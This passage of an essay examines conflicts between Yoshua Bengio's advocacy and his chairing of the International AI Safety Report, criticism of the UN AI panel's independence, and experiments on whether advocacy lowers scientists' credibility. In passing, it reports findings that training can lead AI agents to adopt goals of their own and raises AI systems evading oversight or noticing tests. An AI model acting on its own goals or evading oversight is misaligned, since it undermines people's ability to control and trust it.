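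Bengio was explaining how he reconciles his roles, arguing that an institution should keep evidence and policy apart but a scientist can work on both in different places. He was also open about his policy work, which made this a better disclosure than his letters on California's bills, where he left out his chairmanship. But a scientist's preferences can still affect how he reads an ambiguous experiment, even when the two institutions are separate. On the UN panel, 39 colleagues can correct him, so his argument supports the UN's arrangement better than the one he works under as Chair.

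He also found it hard to keep the roles apart when answering questions. When a journalist asked about the future of the media, Bengio said that developers could build AI "heavily focused on honest answers and factuality", though this might not be the most profitable approach. This is close to the argument for LawZero's Scientist AI, but he didn't mention LawZero. Ressa handled a similar moment better by saying she was speaking "not as a panel chair" before urging journalists to take the issue to the public.

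### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel had asked the public to trust its members without showing how it protected their independence from companies and governments. The five researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and did not doubt its members' integrity. The article disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

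Their complaint about money and interests is the easiest to confirm. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members. This matters because Germany, for example, has also promised money to LawZero and can nominate an adviser to the International AI Safety Report. There may be nothing wrong with these connections, but readers have to find them for themselves.

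Tucker and colleagues also thought the members had smoothed over their disagreements, although the panel's mandate was to document them. According to the disclaimer, the text reflects "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The critics misquoted this as saying that no member endorses every point, which is a stronger claim. Ressa confused matters further by telling journalists that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on". If members need not endorse every point, some findings may go beyond that minimum. The panel listed seven areas where it could not draw confident conclusions, including jobs and the effectiveness of governance, but these are gaps in the evidence, and readers still can't tell where the members disagreed.

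Another objection was that the UN panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it had warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues cited an estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. This is not their best example, because the estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests models but doesn't sell them. Their general point still holds, because readers can't see how the panel's members allowed for a company's interest in its own results.

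The critics noticed that the text emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are also research interests of some of the most prominent members, but they didn't name Bengio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven areas of findings, including economics, human rights and child safety, so the coverage was not confined to his concerns. Tucker and colleagues made a stronger criticism when they said that nobody outside the panel could tell how the members had ranked their topics.

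Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traced the panel's definition of AI to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The definition is weak evidence of his influence, because much of it closely follows the OECD's. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity already involves political assumptions. If so, appointing a chair with no public opinions would not have removed those assumptions.

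In July the UN panel said its briefs were likely to cover subjects including the environment, child safety and governance. Its first brief, on 21 September, was instead about the breach of Hugging Face and the risk of losing control of AI. The July list was open-ended, and the breach was a good reason to change plans. According to the UN, the members distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

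They also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and Bengio said the incident raised "serious questions" about how developers train them. He has held that view for years, but it is also the argument for LawZero, which had announced its Canadian and German funding five days earlier. The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists his post at LawZero. The resolution required him to disclose such an interest but did not require him to withdraw from the drafting.

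### Answers to the critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated in its FAQ, written before the July meeting in Geneva, that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN had therefore already addressed the question when the critics wrote that it was unclear whether governments filtered the panel's work. According to a note in the preliminary report, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel's members on content. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, less than two weeks before publication (UN transcript, 2026), but a briefing gives governments no right to change the text.

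Governments also influence the panel by appointing its members, and in 2027 they can reconsider whether it should continue in its present form. The members have written that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which makes its control of its own agenda less certain.

A newspaper seems to have uncovered more about donors than the academics have. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgement supports the critics' view that naming donors is not enough, though it does not amount to admitting that a conflict changed a finding.

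### The same tests for the AI report

Tucker and colleagues proposed that the UN panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, publish records of its deliberations, and describe disagreements in calibrated language. They also proposed that the UN and its member states manage interests and funding through public declarations and a committee that can make people step aside, pool donations, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

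The table divides these proposals into narrower tests and applies them to the International AI Safety Report.

| Test | What the AI report does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for settling disagreements | The Chair decides; Expert Advisory Panel members can record dissent | Pass |
| Definition of consensus | None in the 2024 rules | Fail |
| Explanation of priorities | Reasons given for the 2026 scope, but no method for ranking topics | Partial |
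| Records of deliberation and replies to reviewers | Unpublished | Fail |
| Competing views | Set out on subjects such as loss of control | Pass |
| Calibrated language | No fixed scale of likelihood | Fail |
| Public declarations of interests | Affiliations only | Fail |
| Committee that can make people step aside | None in the 2024 rules; private arrangements may exist | Cannot be judged |
| Balance among authors | Sceptics and worried scientists both take part | Pass |
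| Conditions on funding | The UK government supports the secretariat on unclear terms | Cannot be judged |
| Secretariat separate from the science | Staff advise on choosing writers and coordinate edits | Fail |

When contributors to the AI report disagree, Bengio decides. Anyone can look this up, so the report does better than the UN panel on the first test. But the tests, which Tucker and colleagues designed for a group of 40, mostly measure how much outsiders can see, so an assessment could pass nearly all of them even if one person controlled every sentence.

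The AI report also disclosed more about its sources, at least in the two editions that marked company references with asterisks. The UN panel's reference list has no such marks.

The AI report compares worst with the UN panel on the separation of its secretariat. The UN panel's drafting staff answer to the members on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Part of the AI report's secretariat works for the UK government, and the rest works for Mila. Published documents don't show whether the secretariat's staff have ever used their position to influence the text.

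The lack of public declarations would be easier to fix, at least in Bengio's case. He had to declare his interests to join the UN panel, so he could publish the same declaration in the next International AI Safety Report.

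## Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

Researchers have tested whether campaigning makes people trust a scientist less, mostly by asking Americans to judge fictional climate scientists. The experience of Bengio and the IPCC chairs can't show this either way. There is also an older argument about whether scientists should keep evidence and advocacy apart even if the public doesn't mind.

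### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke made a well-known case for separating scientists' roles in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) place his roles on a spectrum. "Pure scientists" report facts, "honest brokers" widen policymakers' choices by discussing a range of possible policies, and "issue advocates" narrow those choices by pressing for particular policies.

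Suppose a legislator worried about dangerous AI models asks two scientists for help. One, an advocate, explains why she should vote for SB 1047. The other, an honest broker, describes that bill, a licensing system, voluntary standards and the option of doing nothing, along with the evidence on each, and leaves the choice to her.

Bengio's letters are clearly advocacy in this sense. He and the other signatories called SB 1047 the "bare minimum", telling legislators that anything weaker would be inadequate. The AI report only partly makes up for this, because it doesn't offer the full comparison of policies that an honest broker would.

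Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects more strongly to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which a scientist claims to report only facts while steering people towards one policy. By that standard, a signed letter is an honest way to campaign, and a slanted assessment is the greater danger. Pielke also thought a group of experts with varied views could usually do the honest broker's job better than one person. His argument therefore counts more against Bengio's final say over the report than against Bengio's letters.

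### How much evidence is enough

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, disputes the assumption behind strict separation that scientists can finish judging the evidence before their values come into it. Her argument is based on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim. Evidence rarely settles a claim completely, so scientists have to decide how much is enough. They will raise false alarms if they demand too little and miss real dangers if they demand too much. Where to set the standard depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

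Suppose missing a real danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A scientist trying to minimise expected harm should issue a warning once the probability of danger passes 10%, because a one in ten chance of the larger harm is as bad as a nine in ten chance of the smaller one. A colleague who considers the two mistakes equally bad would wait until the probability passed 50%, so the two scientists could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to issue a warning.

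Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, had argued in the 1950s that scientists could avoid this problem by reporting the probability and letting policymakers decide what to do about it. The IPCC's likelihood scale comes close to this, but it would be hard to apply to loss of control. Douglas argues that values also enter earlier, when scientists classify ambiguous observations. In one of her examples, a study of the chemical dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. AI researchers make similar decisions when they judge whether a model that mentions being tested is really aware of the test.

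In Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence a claim needs but can't count as evidence for it. By that standard, Bengio could reasonably include a poorly understood catastrophe in the report because overlooking it would be so harmful, but not call it more probable because he wanted a law passed. Readers would struggle to tell from the finished text which he had done.

If Douglas is right, no chair can keep values out of the report. But that isn't a reason for one scientist's values to set the standard of evidence for about thirty governments with different attitudes to risk. The writers could state the standard they used, or several people with different values could agree on one. Either way, the Chair would be free to campaign or not.

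### Whether it helps to be open

Defenders of outspoken scientists also argue that people can check for a bias they know about, but not for one that a scientist hides. Bengio's letters support this argument, because readers who learned from them that he favoured SB 1047 could tell which passages of the January 2025 report to compare with the bill. They would not have known to do this if he had kept his view private.

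However, Bengio could give readers the same information by declaring his views at the front of the report. They would then know what to check for, and he would not have to lobby anyone.

*Values in environmental research* describes two experiments on how the public views scientists who acknowledge their values. The results suggest that acknowledging them may lower a scientist's credibility. The effect depended on factors such as whether the public shared the scientist's values, whether the conclusions fitted those values, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. A chair who declares strong views might therefore lose some readers' trust. That would not justify hiding those views, because a chair who keeps people's trust by concealing a relevant fact doesn't deserve it.

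### Experiments on backing a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most commonly cited experiment on this question in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. According to IFLScience, 1,235 people took part. A team member wrote in The Conversation that each participant read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work.

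The researchers varied what Wilson said. According to the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), he did one of six things:

- reported a recent finding
- discussed the risks of climate change
- weighed the pros and cons of several policies
- called for action in general terms
- supported limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants
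- supported building more nuclear power plants

Wilson lost credibility only when he supported nuclear power. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reported in 2016 that this loss was slight and that the researchers thought people might be reacting more to the issue than to the advocacy. The coal message supports that interpretation, because it also named a specific policy but did not detectably reduce Wilson's credibility.

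This is good evidence that advocacy doesn't automatically ruin a scientist's reputation, but weaker evidence that it does no harm at all. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, only about 200 people read each message, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Wilson's advocacy was also mild. Participants saw a single post, not the interview, and they rated all six messages as more scientific than political. People are much less likely to see a letter urging legislators to pass a particular bill as science. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the consequences.

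Beall and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first experiment, ran a second one in late 2015. They showed 2,453 American adults an excerpt from an opinion article by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In the others he also proposed a law, either one that most people would accept or one likely to divide them. Participants then rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

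The results depended heavily on the subject. When Wilson called for compulsory annual flu vaccination, his rating fell by 0.38 points compared with the version that only gave information. It rose by 0.26 when he called for restrictions on building near the coast, another divisive policy, and by 0.29 when he proposed tax rebates for solar panels. The divisive proposals on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference. Beall and colleagues suggested that compulsory vaccination affects everyone personally, while most people don't own land on the coast.

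Most Californians had as little personally at stake in SB 1047 as they would in a coastal building rule, so Bengio may have lost little credibility with them, or even gained some. Investors and AI companies had much more at stake and might have reacted more like the people Wilson wanted to vaccinate.

Participants also rated Wilson's possible motives. Those who thought he wanted personal promotion found him less credible on all four subjects, but believing that he was expressing his political views had no significant association with credibility. For Bengio, this suggests that LawZero could damage trust more than his support for a law, if people see the nonprofit's government funding as a personal reward. But the researchers didn't randomly assign beliefs about Wilson's motives, so people who already distrusted him may have assumed that his motives were selfish. Many Americans already had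 a low opinion of climate scientists' motives. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

### When a journal endorses a candidate

The largest losses of trust appeared in an experiment on party politics. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, and told half of them about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

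Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of *Nature* by 0.85 standard deviations for being well informed and by 0.63 for being unbiased. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

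The endorsement affected behaviour too. Zhang offered participants a choice of sources for articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't been told about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had been told. A legislator who stops reading the AI report because of its Chair would be doing something similar.

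Yet participants' beliefs about climate change hardly changed. When shown a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely to accept the statement as those who did not. People may therefore lose trust in a source and still believe a particular finding. But most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021. Fewer people have settled views on whether AI systems can evade oversight, so their trust in the source might matter more.

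The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. A chair with a long record of public advocacy might therefore lose little trust by signing another letter. But people who expected him to sign may already have trusted him less because of his earlier advocacy.

In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the main result, a strong effect on trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence for another of Zhang's results, a small loss of trust in American scientists generally.

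Bengio has backed bills, not candidates, and a bill can attract support from both parties. But AI regulation may be turning into a partisan issue in the United States, where Trump has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes". If that continues, people may treat support for an AI law as a sign of party loyalty, and Zhang's experiment will become a better guide than Kotcher's to how they react.

In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a similar penalty for individual academics. They asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academic profiles with different political affiliations. Respondents rated politically neutral scientists the most credible, and credibility fell as a scientist's political posts became stronger.

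### Protesters

Newer experiments cover activism, which is usually more confrontational than advocacy. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare two climate scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other spoke to the media. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both about equally.

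In the descriptions, however, the activist also saw no strong divide between research and politics, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Participants may have been reacting to those statements rather than to the activism. If so, the experiment is more relevant to a chair who mixes the two roles than to one who writes to politicians but keeps the roles apart.

In a second experiment, with 636 people, the activist scientist had been arrested while trying to block a train. Confidence in the activist's findings averaged 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for those of a scientist who only taught and did research. Trust in other scientists working on the same subject also fell slightly. People on the left and those with more trust in science reacted less strongly.

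Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no loss of trust in environmental scientists generally when one scientist supported a protest. They showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions a scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or took part in it, and in others no scientist was involved. The data were about 38 times more likely if Fraser's role had no effect on this trust than if it had one. Taking part also didn't appear to make Fraser less credible than endorsing did, although the evidence for this was weak.

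### Why the results differ

The table compares the main effects in standard deviations. The figures for Beall and colleagues are approximate conversions based on the overall spread of their credibility ratings.

| Experiment | Action tested | Comparison | Change in trust or credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Supporting nuclear power | Other posts by the same scientist | Slight fall |
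| Kotcher and colleagues | Supporting limits on coal emissions | Other posts by the same scientist | None detected |
| Beall and colleagues | Supporting compulsory flu vaccination | Giving information only | Fall of about 0.3 |
| Beall and colleagues | Supporting rebates for solar panels | Giving information only | Rise of about 0.2 |
| Zhang | *Nature* endorsing Biden | *Nature* announcing a new design | Fall of 0.6 to 0.9 among Trump supporters |
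| Thürmer and colleagues | Attending rallies and writing to politicians | Speaking to the media | Fall of 0.15 in competence |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Being arrested at a protest | Teaching and research | Fall of 0.5 in the credibility of findings |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joining a protest | Endorsing the protest | None detected |

The results differ partly because the researchers used different comparisons. Thürmer and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on protest didn't include a scientist who stayed out of activism. If endorsing a protest and joining it reduce trust in a scientist equally, comparing the two will show no loss. This could explain why joining the protest seemed to do Fraser no harm. It doesn't explain the result for environmental scientists in general, because Dablander's team also asked people who had read about a protest without Fraser for their views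 of these scientists.

How much participants noticed probably also matters. Thürmer's participants each read about two scientists, one after the other, so the difference between them was hard to miss. Dablander's participants read about Fraser in the middle of a news story. When the researchers asked those who had seen the versions with Fraser to describe the coverage, only 29% mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest. Most people who come across the AI report will pay even less attention to its Chair's other activities. An opponent who wanted to discredit the report could change that by drawing attention to both the letters and the chairmanship.

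The effect also depends on the policy and the audience. Kotcher's participants accepted a scientist's advocacy for limits on coal but not for nuclear power, and most of the loss of trust in Zhang's experiment came from supporters of the candidate *Nature* opposed. An average across the public can therefore hide a serious loss of trust in the group that most needs convincing. For the AI report, that group includes governments and legislators who doubt that AI is dangerous.

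How scientists advocate may also affect their credibility. Thürmer and colleagues cite 2024 research by Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler suggesting that scientists can limit the damage by acting as honest brokers and not claiming that their knowledge should determine policy. They also suggest that scientists who protest should say they are acting as private citizens. Pachauri made a similar distinction when he backed a climate target, but a headline still gave his IPCC title.

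### What people say they want

Surveys find more support for advocacy than the worst experimental results would suggest. In a 68-country survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, published in 2025, 54% of people supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it, according to Thürmer and colleagues. In a separate survey in the United States, 51% of people thought that scientists should take an active part in policy debates, a view held by 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

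Cologna and colleagues (2021) found that most climate scientists, and most citizens in Germany and the United States, supported policy advocacy by climate researchers, though support was lower among the citizens. Scientists who judge what is acceptable by asking their colleagues may therefore overestimate the public's tolerance for advocacy.

People can also want science to influence politics while wanting scientists to stay out of it. *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of German surveys, found that 56% of respondents asked about climate change in September 2019 thought political decisions should be based on science, compared with 81% of those asked about the coronavirus in April 2020. Agreement that scientists should not get involved in politics also rose. Holding both views is close to supporting a policy-neutral assessment.

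These surveys measure opinions about scientists in general, so they are a poor guide to opinions about a chair. Someone could welcome Bengio's letters from an ordinary professor but object to them from the person who decides how an official report describes the evidence, because they expect that person to be impartial.

### What the experiments leave out

Wilson, Fraser and Thürmer's activists spoke only for themselves, and none of them led an assessment for governments or had the final say over other scientists' words. *Nature* is a closer match, since its readers rely on its editors to judge other people's research. If people hold a chair to the same standard, Bengio's advocacy could reduce trust more than the experiments on individual scientists suggest. But learning that more than 100 experts worked on the AI report might reassure readers, and an individual scientist posting on Facebook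 doesn't have that support.

The experiments were also very short. Participants typically read a few paragraphs and answered questions straight away, while Bengio has campaigned for years. Each new letter might reduce trust in him a little more, or people might get used to his advocacy. Zhang acknowledged that a single experiment couldn't show how long the effects last.

The report's main audience is legislators and officials, not the public. They have advisers, know many of the experts personally, and often look for evidence that supports a position they already hold. They might forgive advocacy, since they deal with advocates every day, or they might use it as an excuse to ignore the report. The study by Alabrese and colleagues included journalists, who are a professional audience but, unlike legislators, don't have to vote on bills.

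Bengio also needs the trust of other scientists, because he relies on sceptical colleagues to write and review the report. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. Colleagues can judge a scientist by reading the research, so they may care less about the letters than the public does. They may also notice a slanted sentence that the public would miss.

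The experiments in the table used only American participants, and all but one were about health, weather or climate. The AI report is meant for governments around the world. In the 68-country study, Americans who trusted scientists more were much more likely to want them involved in public life, but this link was weaker in some countries and reversed in others. A letter that makes Americans trust Bengio less might therefore not affect his reputation in other countries.

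An experiment on the AI report itself could also test ways to restore lost trust. Researchers could tell officials about Bengio's campaigning, then tell some of them that a second scientist with opposing views had agreed to the report's wording on loss of control. If that restored most of the lost trust, the governments behind the report would have a good reason to appoint a co-chair and less reason to ask Bengio to stop writing letters.
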